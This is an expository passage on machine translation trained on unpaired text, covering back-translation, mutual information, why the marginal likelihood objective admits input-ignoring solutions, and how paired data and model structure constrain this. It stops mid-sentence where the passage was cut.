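# Unsupervised training objectives that a model can maximise while ignoring its input, and mutual-information constraints as a remedy

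## Conditional models, unpaired text and mutual information

A conditional model gives a probability to every possible output for a given input. In English-to-German translation, for example, the input $x$ is an English sentence, the output $y$ is a German sentence, and $p(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ as a translation of $x$. Some objectives for training such a model without example translations reward only output that resembles real German, so a model can maximise them while ignoring its input. One proposed remedy is to constrain the mutual information between input and output, which measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output.

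### What a translation model computes

A neural translation model produces its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y|x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

$y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. Each factor depends on the English source and the German so far, but the German alone often narrows the choice considerably. After "Guten", a German speaker expects "Tag", "Morgen" or "Abend", and the English only determines which one. Without $x$, the formula is a language model, which models how likely sentences are in German regardless of what they translate. *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) likewise describes the half of the translation networks of the time that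 generates the output as essentially a language model with access to the source.

Ordinary training uses paired data (a parallel corpus), such as English sentences $x$, each with a German translation $y$. Training adjusts the model to raise the sum of $\log p(y|x)$ over the pairs. A model that ignored the English would score poorly on this objective, because it would have to spread its probability over every plausible German sentence and would give very little to the correct translation.

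### Why people train on unpaired text

Sentence pairs exist only where somebody has translated something, so monolingual data, meaning text with no translations attached, is much more plentiful. For English and German, Sennrich and colleagues had 4.2 million sentence pairs, against 160 million German sentences and 118 million English ones without a translation. For Turkish and English they had 320,000 pairs and 177 million English sentences. *Iterative Back-Translation for Neural Machine Translation* (Hoang, Koehn and colleagues, 2018) used English and Farsi pairs containing about 2.2 million English words, along with 2.15 billion words of monolingual English, nearly a thousand times as much. For Farsi, the ratio of monolingual to paired text was 27 to 1.

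Both kinds of data have grown since, but unpaired text is still far more plentiful than paired text. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), in *HPLT 3.0*, extracted 30 trillion tokens of text in almost 200 languages from web archives. They then searched that text for sentences in 28 European languages that matched an English sentence in meaning, and found about 1.1 billion pairs, or 681 million after removing duplicates, with 13.1 billion English words in them. Czech, one of the better-supplied languages, has 126 billion tokens of monolingual text and 57.9 million pairs containing 1.09 billion English words. Even if a Czech word takes two or three tokens, there is roughly forty to sixty times as much unpaired text as paired. For languages with less written material, good-quality parallel corpora are typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller than those of well-supplied languages, and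 often cover only a narrow range of subjects, according to Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026) in *Back-Translation Still Matters*.

So there is a strong incentive to use the unpaired text, but a German sentence alone is not a training example for $p(y|x)$, because $x$ is missing.

Sennrich and colleagues tried two ways of supplying the missing English source text. The first was to put a one-word placeholder where the English should be, and to mix these examples with real pairs in equal numbers. This slightly raised a single English-to-German model's score on a 2015 news test, from 22.8 to 23.2 BLEU (a measure, out of 100, of how far a translation's wording overlaps with a human one). But they could not keep raising the share of placeholder examples, because with too many the network, in their word, "unlearns" its conditioning on the source. When the source is uninformative, the best the network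 can do is act as a language model, and the output-layer settings that suit language modelling differ from those that suit translation. The second way was to use machine translation to produce the missing English, which raised the score to 25.7.

### Back-translation

That second method is back-translation. One round of it, for a system that should end up translating English into German, goes like this:

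1. Train a reverse model $q(x|y)$, from German to English, on whatever pairs are available.
2. Give the reverse model a real German sentence $y$ from the monolingual data. It produces an English sentence $\hat{x}$, which may be clumsy or wrong.
3. Keep $(\hat{x}, y)$ as a new training pair, with a synthetic source and a human-written target.
4. Add many such pairs to the real ones and train the forward model $p(y|x)$ on the mixture, so that it gives high probability to $y$ when its input is $\hat{x}$.

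Suppose the German is "Der Zug hat Verspätung" and the reverse model turns it into "The train has delay". The forward model then learns to translate poor English into good German. This does little harm, because a person wrote every German sentence the forward model learns to produce.

Bathla and colleagues tested how much the direction matters. They used a language model with 3 billion parameters, 1,000 pairs of English and Odia (a language of eastern India), and 40,000 monolingual sentences in each language. Training on the pairs alone gave a score of 42.1 for translation into Odia on XCOMET-XXL, an automatic quality metric. Adding back-translation raised this to 66.3. They also reversed the direction, with the human sentence as input and the model's own translation as the target, so each cycle trained the model on its previous mistakes. After three cycles, 99% of the output that should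 have been in Odia contained no Odia script, and most of it was English.

Synthetic data can help despite errors on the source side, but not if there are too many. Hoang and colleagues trained three English-to-German reverse models for different lengths of time and used each to make synthetic data for a German-to-English system, which scored 29.6 BLEU without synthetic data. The reverse model with the least training scored only 10.6 BLEU, and its data brought no gain. Data from a model trained for ten times as many steps raised the German-to-English score to 31.1, and data from one trained until it stopped improving raised it to 32.5.

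However, the most accurate synthetic source sentences do not always train the best model. A reverse model gives a probability to every English sentence. Beam search looks for the most probable one, while sampling draws one at random according to those probabilities. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (Edunov et al., 2018) compared the two for English to German, with 5.2 million real pairs and 24 million synthetic ones. Averaged over five test sets, the system scored 31.0 without synthetic data, 31.8 with beam search and 33.5 with sampling. Yet the sampled sentences were visibly less faithful, and one began with "Mr President", which had no counterpart in the German. The paper attributes the result to the regularity of beam search's English, which a model learns to fit quickly and gets little from, while sampling exposes it to more of the variety in real sentences. Sampling loses this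 advantage where real pairs are scarce and the reverse model is weak, as in the Odia experiment, where beam search scored 72.6 and sampling 66.3.

### Taking turns

Since a better reverse model makes better synthetic data, an obvious next step is to improve the reverse model as well. In iterative back-translation the two models take turns. Hoang and colleagues set it out as a loop:

1. Train the reverse model, at first on the real pairs only.
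2. Use it to translate the monolingual German into English, and train the forward model on the real pairs together with these synthetic ones.
3. Use the forward model to translate the monolingual English into German. This gives pairs with synthetic German and human-written English, which are the right way round for training the reverse model.
4. Return to the first step with these pairs added, and stop when the models no longer improve.

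Most of the benefit comes early. With 100,000 French-English sentence pairs, ordinary back-translation raised a French-to-English system from 16.7 to 22.1 BLEU, and one and two further rounds raised it to 22.5 and 22.6. For German to English, with far more pairs, one repetition improved a comparable system from 32.5 to 33.6.

The loop can generate synthetic sentences during training instead of translating a whole corpus at a time. Bathla and colleagues do this with a single model for both directions. For each direction, the model takes one training step on real pairs and four on sentences it has just back-translated, then switches to the other direction. Forms of back-translation are still in everyday use, and *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes translation for 1,600 languages, treats it as a standard technique.

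The loop can run without real pairs. In unsupervised translation, the subject of *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (2020), each model learns only from the other's translations of monolingual text, in the hope that an improvement in one direction will improve the other. For this to work, the models need some initial ability to translate. When Bathla and colleagues removed all 1,000 pairs from the Odia experiment, the score into Odia was 23.1, hardly better than the model's 20.1 before any training. They tentatively attribute this to synthetic sentences from a model that could barely translate at the start.

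### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Whether a model's output depends on its input is a question with a numerical answer, and the answer takes three definitions.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For an output $Y$ that takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$,

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural; one nat is about 1.443 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. A coin that comes up heads 90% of the time is easier to predict and has an entropy of 0.469 bits. If a corpus holds 160 million different German sentences and each is equally likely, the entropy is the logarithm of 160 million, about 27.3 bits or 18.9 nats.

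The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For distributions $p$ and $r$ over the same outputs,

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{r(y)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average extra surprise for someone who expects $r$ when the true distribution is $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order of the distributions matters. Taking the 90% coin for a fair one adds an average of 0.531 bits of surprise per toss, while taking a fair coin for the 90% one adds 0.737 bits.

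Mutual information applies this divergence to a conditional model. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that $x$ turns up as an input. Averaging the model over its inputs gives the overall distribution of its outputs,

$$p(y) = \sum_x p(y|x)\, q(x)$$

and the mutual information is the average divergence of $p(y|x)$ from $p(y)$:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_x q(x)\, D_{KL}\big(p(y|x) \,\|\, p(y)\big)$$

Xu, Niu and Carpuat (2020) use this form in *Dual Reconstruction* to measure how far a model's translations depend on the source, with $q(x)$ uniform over the sentences of a monolingual corpus. For each input, the formula compares the model's output distribution with its average over inputs. An English sentence contributes a lot if it shifts the probabilities of the German sentences far from their average. If no input shifts them, then $p(y|x) = p(y)$ for every $x$, so each divergence is zero and so is the mutual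 information.

There is a second way to write the same quantity. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, so the sum splits in two:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_x q(x) \sum_y p(y|x) \log p(y|x) \;-\; \sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$$

The second sum has lost its $x$ because averaging $p(y|x)$ over the inputs gives $p(y)$. Together with its minus sign, it is the entropy $H(Y)$. The first sum is the negative of the conditional entropy $H(Y|X)$, the uncertainty about the output that remains, on average, for someone who has seen the input. Hence

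$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

which is uncertainty before seeing the input minus uncertainty after.

A two-word translation example shows that the two formulas agree. Suppose the inputs "yes" and "no" are equally frequent, the outputs are "ja" and "nein", and the model picks the right one 90% of the time. Half of its outputs are then "ja", since $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Given the input, the two outputs have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so $H(Y|X)$ is 0.469 bits. The difference is 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats. The other formula measures how far the output distribution for each input diverges from the overall output distribution. The first is split 90 to 10 and the second is even, so the divergence is also 0.531 bits for either input.

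If the model is always right, seeing the input leaves no uncertainty about the output, and the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two outputs. If the model tosses a fair coin whatever the input, the input doesn't help predict the output, and the mutual information is 0. The perfect translator, the 90% translator and the coin-tossing model all produce "ja" half the time, so their German output alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

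## How ignoring the input can maximise the objective

The usual objective for monolingual data depends only on the German output, so it can't distinguish a perfect translator from one that picks German sentences at random.

### The monolingual objective

A German sentence with no English attached can still be a training example if the missing English counts as an unobserved variable. Cotterell and Kreutzer (2018), in *Explaining and Generalizing Back-Translation through Wake-Sleep*, describe translated text as the product of two steps: an English sentence $x$ comes from some distribution $q(x)$, and the translation model then turns it into a German sentence $y$. For $q(x)$ they draw sentences at random from an English corpus. Since nobody knows which $x$ lies behind a given $y$, the model's probability for $y$ is the average over all of them, $p_\theta(y) = \sum_x p_\theta(y|x)\, q(x)$, known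 as the marginal likelihood. The $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $p(y)$ without it is from here on the distribution of real German sentences. Training on monolingual data should raise its logarithm, averaged over real German:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p(y) \log p_\theta(y)$$

There are far too many English sentences to compute the sum inside the logarithm, and Cotterell and Kreutzer derive back-translation as one round of an approximate method for maximising $J$. But suppose that somebody could maximise it exactly. Writing $\log p_\theta(y)$ as $\log p(y)$ minus $\log \frac{p(y)}{p_\theta(y)}$ gives

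$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p(y) \log p(y) - \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = -H(p) - D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the German text, so training can't change it. The highest possible value of $J$ is therefore $-H(p)$, and a model reaches it exactly when the divergence is zero, that is, when its average output distribution matches the distribution of real German text.

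That condition concerns only the average. Take a model that gives every German sentence its real-world frequency whatever the English, so that $p_\theta(y|x) = p(y)$. Its average output distribution is

$$\sum_x p(y)\, q(x) = p(y) \sum_x q(x) = p(y)$$

and it therefore maximises $J$. This is the input-ignoring solution, which Xu and colleagues call degenerate. Mariooryad, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning the joint distribution of two sequences*, make the same observation about models that relate text to speech: a flexible enough model can ignore the text completely and still get the overall distribution of speech right.

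The solution that ignores the input is one of many. In *Language Model-Driven Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2019) point out that matching the average is necessary for correct translation but not sufficient, and they write this condition as a system of linear equations. Suppose there were only 1,000 English sentences and 1,000 German ones. A model would have 999 free probabilities for each English sentence (the last is fixed because they sum to one), or 999,000 in all. Matching the German frequencies supplies 999 independent equations, which leaves 998,001 degrees of freedom. This is why *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2018) calls translation from monolingual data alone an "ill-posed task".

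### Two English sentences and two German ones

With "yes" and "no" in English and "ja" and "nein" in German, all equally frequent, one number describes the models that matter. Let $a$ be the probability that the model picks the right translation, for either input. The share of "ja" in its output is then $0.5a + 0.5(1-a) = 0.5$, and $a$ has dropped out. The objective is

$$J = 0.5 \log_2 0.5 + 0.5 \log_2 0.5 = -1 \text{ bit}$$

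for every value of $a$.

| $a$ | Behaviour | Objective | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always right | −1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | right 90% of the time | −1 bit | 0.531 bits |
| 0.5 | ignores the input | −1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0 | always swaps the two words | −1 bit | 1 bit |

The objective gives the correct translator, the coin-tosser and the swapper the same score. Because the score doesn't change with $a$, its gradient is zero everywhere along the line, and training would leave $a$ where it started. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that the final model depends on the initial parameters, and they start theirs from rough translations made by an older kind of statistical system.

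The objective does rule out some models. One that produces "ja" 75% of the time for either input scores −1.21 bits, and one that always produces "ja" scores minus infinity because it gives "nein" no probability. Unequal frequencies rule out more models. If "yes" and "ja" each have a frequency of 70%, the swapper produces "ja" only 30% of the time and scores −1.37 bits, against −0.88 for the correct translator. Li, Chen and Asoodeh (2026), in *Learning from Totally Unpaired Data via Minimum Conditional Entropy Coupling*, similarly find that they can distinguish categories using unpaired data only when the categories differ in frequency. However, unequal frequencies don't rule out a model that ignores its input and produces "ja" 70% of the time at random, which also scores −0.88. Li and colleagues exclude this solution by assuming in advance that the input nearly determines the output, an assumption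 that the unpaired data can't confirm.

Some other objectives do reward ignoring the input. Suppose a language model scores the translator's German, and training raises the average score, $\sum_y p_\theta(y) \log p(y)$, which is the marginal likelihood objective with the two distributions swapped. With the 70% frequencies, the correct translator gets −0.88 bits, but a model that always produces "ja" gets $\log_2 0.7$, or −0.51, which is the maximum. Liu, Chen and Deng, who trained classifiers without labels in *Unsupervised Sequence Classification using Sequential Output Statistics* (2017), think this probably explains why an earlier method so easily ended up predicting one output for everything. Their own objective has the same form as the marginal likelihood and heavily penalises a model for leaving out any output that occurs in real text.

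So an input-ignoring model can maximise $J$ only if it varies its output in the right proportions, using some source of variation other than the input. A deterministic function that ignores its input can't do this, because it always returns the same output. A translation model can do it, because it gives a probability to every output, and sampling from those probabilities supplies the variation. *Towards Principled Unsupervised Learning* (Sutskever, Jozefowicz and colleagues, 2015) makes the general point that a perfect predictor is among the optima of an objective that matches output distributions, but there can be other optima that predict badly.

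The correct translator maximises the objective only if the two corpora have matching content, whereas a model that ignores its input can maximise it for any pair of corpora. Suppose "yes" makes up 50% of the English but "ja" makes up 60% of the German, perhaps because the corpora came from different places. The correct translator still produces "ja" half the time and scores −1 bit. A model that ignores its input and produces "ja" 60% of the time scores −0.971 bits, which is the maximum. A model that depends on its input can also reach this score by turning "no" into "ja" one time in five, so the objective still doesn't single out the models that ignore the input.

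### Memorising is not the same as ignoring

With a finite corpus, $p(y)$ is usually the frequency of each sentence in the corpus. If the corpus has $N$ distinct sentences, each has probability $1/N$ and every other German sentence has probability zero. To maximise $J$, a model must reproduce this distribution exactly, which requires memorising the corpus.

Xu and colleagues describe the degenerate solution as one that both ignores the source and memorises the training text. The two properties often come together, but either can occur without the other:

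- A model that picks one of the $N$ German sentences at random, whatever the English, memorises and ignores.
- A model that works as a lookup table, with a different German sentence for each of $N$ English ones, memorises but depends completely on its input. It is also optimal, whether or not the entries in the table are correct translations.
- An ordinary language model ignores the English without memorising the corpus. It spreads probability over plausible German sentences that it has never seen, and so falls short of the optimum on this corpus.

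Xu and colleagues' Turkish-English experiments used 0.8 million monolingual sentences. If these are all different, the entropy is $\ln 800{,}000$, and the best possible value of the objective is −13.6 nats per sentence. Their English language model had a perplexity of 79 on validation text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so this is about 4.4 nats per token, or 87 nats for a 20-token sentence. A model that has memorised the corpus therefore loses only 13.6 nats on a whole sentence, which is about what the language model loses on three tokens, but it scores minus infinity on a sentence from outside the corpus.

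A genuine translator also does badly on this objective. If $q(x)$ covers only the sentences of an English corpus, most of the German sentences have no counterpart there, and a good translator gives them almost no probability for any $x$ in the corpus. Xu and colleagues met this problem when estimating $p_\theta(y)$, because $p_\theta(y|x)$ is close to zero for most source sentences drawn at random. So with finite corpora, exact maximisation favours memorising over translating. Models that memorise get the same score whether or not their output depends on the English.

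### What pairs add

Paired data changes the objective to

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log p_\theta(y|x)$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the distribution of true translation pairs. The same rearrangement as before gives

$$L(\theta) = -H(Y|X) - \sum_x q(x)\, D_{KL}\big(p(y|x) \,\|\, p_\theta(y|x)\big)$$

Each English sentence now has its own divergence, so a model can't offset an error on one input with an opposite error on another. The maximum is $-H(Y|X)$, and only the true conditional distribution reaches it.

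A model that ignores its input has to use one distribution for every $x$. The best choice is the overall distribution $p(y)$, which scores $-H(Y)$. Its shortfall is therefore

$$H(Y) - H(Y|X) = I(X;Y)$$

the mutual information of the true pairs. Ignoring the input costs exactly as much as the input has to tell about the output, and it is free only if the true pairs are independent. In the two-word example, $L$ is $\log_2 a$: 0 for the correct translator, −1 bit for the coin-tosser and minus infinity for the swapper.

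In real translation, ignoring the source text makes predictions much worse. In Xu and colleagues' German-to-English experiments, the translation model had a validation perplexity of 6.7, compared with 74 for an English language model. Access to the German text made the correct English tokens about eleven times as probable on average, a gain of 2.4 nats per token. This is a rough estimate because the two models differed in size, design and training data.

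When training combines monolingual text with paired data, the pairs can resolve the ambiguity that the monolingual text leaves. Mariooryad and colleagues write their loss as a weighted sum of three divergences, one for each kind of sequence alone and one for the pairs. Only the divergence for the pairs depends on which $x$ belongs with which $y$. In the two-word example, the monolingual part of the loss does not depend on $a$, so even a tiny weight on the pairs makes $a=1$ the only optimum.

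A few pairs can also help a lot in practice. Mariooryad and colleagues needed only five minutes of paired data to relate spelling to speech sounds, given a large amount of unpaired data. Sutskever and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits so that runs of 20 predictions would have the same statistics as a long text encoded in digits. This alone didn't produce an accurate classifier. With four labelled digits the error rate was 4.7%, and with two it was 72%. Some of the difficulty may have come from the training method, which they describe as fragile, rather than the objective.

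### Marginal distribution regularisation

In 2018, Wang, Xia and colleagues, in *Dual Transfer Learning for Neural Machine Translation with Marginal Distribution Regularization*, turned the matching condition into an addition to paired training. A perfect translator should satisfy $p(y) = \sum_x p_\theta(y|x)\, q(x)$ for every German sentence, but a model trained on a limited set of pairs may not. They therefore maximise the likelihood of the pairs subject to this condition on a monolingual corpus. In practice they replace the strict condition with a penalty for each monolingual sentence,

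$$\Big[\log \hat{p}(y) - \log \sum_x p_\theta(y|x)\, \hat{q}(x)\Big]^2$$

where $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{q}$ are language models of the two languages. Maximising the marginal likelihood pushes the probability of the corpus sentences as high as it will go. The squared penalty is zero once the translation model agrees with the language model, so it gives much less reason to memorise.

The sum over $x$ is again too large to compute, so the method samples a few source sentences for each $y$ from a reverse model, which gives each $x$ a probability $r(x|y)$. It averages $p_\theta(y|x)\,\hat{q}(x)/r(x|y)$ over these samples. Dividing by $r(x|y)$, as in importance sampling, corrects for the reverse model favouring likely sources.

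On English to French, with 12 million pairs, the penalty raised a basic model from 29.92 to 32.85 BLEU, while ordinary back-translation reached 30.40. On German to English, with 153,000 pairs, the penalty raised the score from 30.99 to 32.35, while back-translation reached 31.76. A follow-up paper, *Semi-Supervised Neural Machine Translation via Marginal Distribution Estimation* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2019), also tried adding the marginal likelihood itself to the paired objective. That raised the scores by 2.90 and 1.25 points, nearly as much as the penalty did. So an objective with a degenerate optimum can still be useful as part of a larger one.

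The paired term protects against the input-ignoring solution, which falls short on the pairs by their full mutual information. The penalty offers no protection because, computed exactly, it is zero for that solution. The combined objective selects the model that best explains the pairs among those that satisfy the matching condition. Training also starts from a model already fitted to the pairs.

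The pairs also help in a less obvious way, because the reverse model was trained on them too. Suppose the reverse model assigns probability 1 to "yes" as the source of "ja", so "yes" is its only proposal. For the correct translator the estimate is $1 \times 0.5 / 1 = 0.5$, which matches the true frequency of "ja". For the coin-tosser it is $0.5 \times 0.5 / 1 = 0.25$, because the estimate misses the half of its "ja" output that comes from "no". The approximate penalty therefore discourages ignoring the input, though the exact one would not. The 2019 experiments probably benefited from this effect, because they used only the two most probable proposals that beam search found for each sentence. When Wang and colleagues compared reverse models scoring from 17.3 to 23.9 BLEU, the better ones generally produced better forward models, although they had expected the quality of the proposals to matter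 little. This result makes sense if the proposals supply part of the information about which sentences belong together.

The paired term offers limited protection because it only constrains the model's output for English sentences that occur in the pairs. In principle, a model could translate those correctly and, for all other English input, draw at random from the remaining German sentences. It would still fit the pairs perfectly and match the German frequencies exactly. A model avoids this only if what it learns from the pairs generalises to other sentences.

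## Why high-capacity models are prone to it

Many models maximise the monolingual objective, and the objective does not favour the ones that ignore their input. If training drifts towards them, the reason must lie in how the model is built or how it learns. Xu and colleagues say that a model needs "enough capacity" to reach the degenerate solution. It has to represent the distribution of German text without using the English, and to reach the exact optimum on a finite corpus it also has to store that corpus.

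### What a decoder can do without the input

Suppose the German text consists of "Guten Tag" and "Gute Nacht" in equal numbers, and the English text of "good day" and "good night". A model that chooses both German words at once can make one depend on the other only through the English. If it ignores the English, it can do no better than pick each word at random, so half of its output is "Guten Nacht" or "Gute Tag". It then scores −2 bits on the monolingual objective, where the maximum is −1 bit. If it uses the English, it can choose both words to match the same source phrase and reach the maximum.

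An autoregressive model produces one word at a time and conditions each on the words before it, so it doesn't need the English. It can pick "Guten" or "Gute" at random and then choose the second word to match, which also scores −1 bit.

The general rule is Proposition 1 of Melis, György and Blunsom (2020), in *Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives to Prevent Posterior Collapse*. Their subject is latent-variable models, where nobody observes the conditioning variable. Training on monolingual German is such a case, because the English is missing. Divide the output into parts $y_1, \dots, y_n$, such as tokens. The model's structure determines which other parts each $y_i$ may depend on directly, known as its parents and written $\mathrm{pa}(i)$. Some or all of the parts may also depend on $x$. The proposition states that a model with this structure can match the data perfectly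 while its output is independent of $x$ if and only if the data satisfy

$$p(y) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid \mathrm{pa}(i))$$

In words, the dependence of each part on its parents must account for all the dependence in the data.

One direction of the proof is by construction. If the data satisfy the equation, let the model assign each part its real-world probability given its parents, regardless of $x$. The product of these probabilities is $p(y)$, so the model fits perfectly without using $x$.

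For the other direction, suppose that a model fits perfectly and its output is independent of $x$.

1. By its structure, the model's probability for $y$ given $x$ is a product of factors $p_\theta(y_i \mid \mathrm{pa}(i), x)$, some of which may lack the $x$.
2. Since $x$ is independent of the whole output, it is independent of $y_i$ and its parents together. It therefore drops out of every factor, which leaves $p_\theta(y) = \prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid \mathrm{pa}(i))$.
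3. The model fits perfectly, so $p_\theta(y) = p(y)$, and the conditional probabilities of the model and the data agree too. Substituting $p$ for $p_\theta$ gives the equation.

In an autoregressive model, a token's parents are all the tokens before it, so the equation becomes the chain rule of probability, which holds for every distribution. Therefore, for any distribution of text, some autoregressive model fits it perfectly without any input.

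At the other extreme, a non-autoregressive translation model produces all its tokens at once, without conditioning any of them on the others. German words don't occur independently of each other, so such a model can't fit the data if it ignores its input. Melis and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why latent-variable models of images seldom ignore their latent variables. Many of these models treat pixels or patches as independent given the latent variable.

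This protection does not guarantee a correct translation, though. In the two-word example, a model that chooses both words at once and fits the German must have at least 1 bit of mutual information between input and output, because the two German words share 1 bit and only the input can link them. But a model that translates "good day" as "Gute Nacht" and "good night" as "Guten Tag" meets that requirement as well as a correct one.

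The independence assumption that provides this protection also has a drawback. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021), in *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, call it unrealistic for natural language and note that non-autoregressive models therefore usually train on another model's translations, which are simpler than human ones.

The proposition is proved, but it concerns only which distributions exist and does not establish which one training will find. A restrictive structure does not guarantee that a trained model will use its input. Posterior collapse, the corresponding failure in latent-variable models, can occur even in linear models.

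### Decipherment with a substitution table

Before neural networks, researchers trained translation systems on unpaired text by treating the foreign language as a cipher for English. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2017) describes this work as its forerunner. The method came from work on actual ciphers. *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior* (2020) cites Knight and Yamada (1999) and Knight et al. (2006), who worked mostly on substitution ciphers, which replace each symbol of the original text with another.

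Ravi and Knight (2011), in *Deciphering Foreign Language*, extended it to ciphers that replace whole words. They assume that an English sentence $e$ comes from a language model $P(e)$, and that a table of probabilities then turns each English word $e_i$ into a cipher word $c_i$. Training looks for the table that maximises

$$\prod_c \sum_e P(e) \prod_i P_\theta(c_i \mid e_i)$$

where the outer product runs over the cipher sentences. This is the marginal likelihood again, with the hidden English as the input and the cipher text as the output. The language model stays as it is during training, and only the table changes.

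The table scores each cipher word given one English word, without access to the cipher words before it. In terms of Proposition 1, no part of the output has parents. A table that ignored the English could only produce cipher words at random according to their frequencies. In Ravi and Knight's example, "I saw the boy. The boy ran.", "boy" makes up two of the nine tokens, counting full stops, but it follows "the" both times. Such a table would give the cipher word for "boy" a probability of 2/9 in every position. With the right key, the English language model can make "boy" more probable after "the".

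On 5,000 short time expressions such as "the next month", with 153 different cipher words, the best version of the method decoded 88.6% of the tokens correctly. On 10,000 full sentences with 3,397 different cipher words, it decoded 80.0% with a language model based on word pairs and 82.5% with one based on triples. For actual translation, one of the models also allowed insertions, deletions and swaps of neighbouring words, but each foreign word still depended on only one English word.

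A better language model helped because it modelled the hidden English and could affect the German output only through the translation table. A neural decoder has its own model of German, so it can predict the order of German words without using the English.

A table has to use its input to fit the text, but it can still pair the wrong words when they occur in similar contexts. One decoded sentence had "fence" where the original had "diploma", and another had "brothers" for "families". Both results are plausible English.

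### Whether a translation model could store its corpus

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a language model can hold. They trained small GPT-style models on random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 704 bits per string. A model that gives a string probability $p$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits. Because random strings have no pattern to learn, any saving on the original 704 bits must come from memorising. As the set of strings grew, the total saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

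Xu and colleagues' Turkish-English model has 92.8 million parameters by their count, and their monolingual corpus has 0.8 million sentences. For the English side, assuming that the sentences are all different and average 20 tokens, the sum goes like this:

1. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 334 million bits, or about 42 megabytes.
2. With the general knowledge of English in their language model, a 20-token sentence takes 87 nats, or 126 bits, to encode.
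3. A model that has memorised the corpus needs only 13.6 nats, or 19.6 bits. Memorising a sentence therefore saves about 106 bits.
4. For 800,000 sentences this comes to 85 million bits, a quarter of the model's capacity.

The corpus would still fit if every sentence were 50 tokens long, the maximum that Xu and colleagues allowed, since it would then take up 236 million bits. This estimate leaves out the capacity needed for general knowledge of English, but the corpus would fit even if the model had no such knowledge. Storing each sentence as a random string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 would take 224 million bits.

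However, the available capacity is probably smaller than 334 million bits. The model uses one table of token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) in three places, and the published parameter count matches a standard model of this design only if the table is counted three times. The encoder, which processes the source sentence, also adds little usable storage if the model ignores the source. Counting the table once and leaving out the encoder gives about 41 million parameters.

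Estimates of bits per parameter also vary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6 bits with an estimate of about 2 by Allen-Zhu and Li, who used synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the measurement with random labels and very small transformers, and finds 0.78 or 0.83 bits, depending on how the line is fitted.

| Bits per parameter | Capacity of 93 million parameters | Capacity of 41 million parameters |
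|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 334 million bits | 149 million bits |
| 2 | 186 million bits | 83 million bits |
| 0.8 | 74 million bits | 33 million bits |

The 85 million bits fit comfortably at 3.6 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, they fit with the larger parameter count but slightly exceed the capacity with the smaller one, and at 0.8 bits they don't fit with either. So the model could probably have memorised all or most of the corpus. This is an extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 20 million parameters, none of them translation models.

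Ordinary training may not fill that capacity. One of Morris and colleagues' models had used only a little over half of its capacity after about 250 training passes through 8 million random strings. Xu and colleagues stopped training when perplexity on held-out text no longer improved, which probably happens long before a model has memorised its corpus.

Larger corpora exceed the model's capacity. For German and English, Xu and colleagues used 5 million monolingual sentences and a model with 98.3 million parameters. The same calculation gives 510 million bits of text and at most 354 million bits of capacity. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised until their capacity was full and then began to learn patterns that apply to new text. But those can be patterns of German alone, so a model too small to memorise the corpus can still ignore the English.

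Limited storage may be one reason a model ignores its input. A lookup table that pairs each English sentence with a different German one also has to store the pairing, which takes another 19.6 bits per sentence. Ignoring the input therefore takes less space than an arbitrary pairing, which matters when space is short. It need not take less space than translating, since a correct translation follows rules that apply to many sentences. Whether training leads to the solution that needs less storage is conjecture.

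### Fluency comes first

Experiments on paired data show that translation models learn to model the target language before they learn to use the source. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, traced each prediction back through the network to measure what share of it came from the source and what share from the translation so far. In an English-to-French model trained on a million sentence pairs, the source's share fell at the start of training, then rose, and later changed only slowly.

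In a 2021 paper, Voita and colleagues examined translations produced at different points in training. For the first 500 steps, every token that an English-to-Russian model produced was one of the ten most frequent in the language. Frequent word pairs and phrases came next. Between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, a language model based on two-word sequences scored the output higher than one based on five-word sequences, so the text was fluent only over short stretches. Words related to the source appeared after that. By 20,000 steps, a quarter of the way through training, translation quality was already good. The researchers found the same order in an older recurrent network and in a decoder-only model trained on the source and target as one continuous text.

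These models had a reason to continue past the first stage, because ignoring the input costs a model the full mutual information of the pairs. The monolingual objective supplies no such reason. Its gradient is
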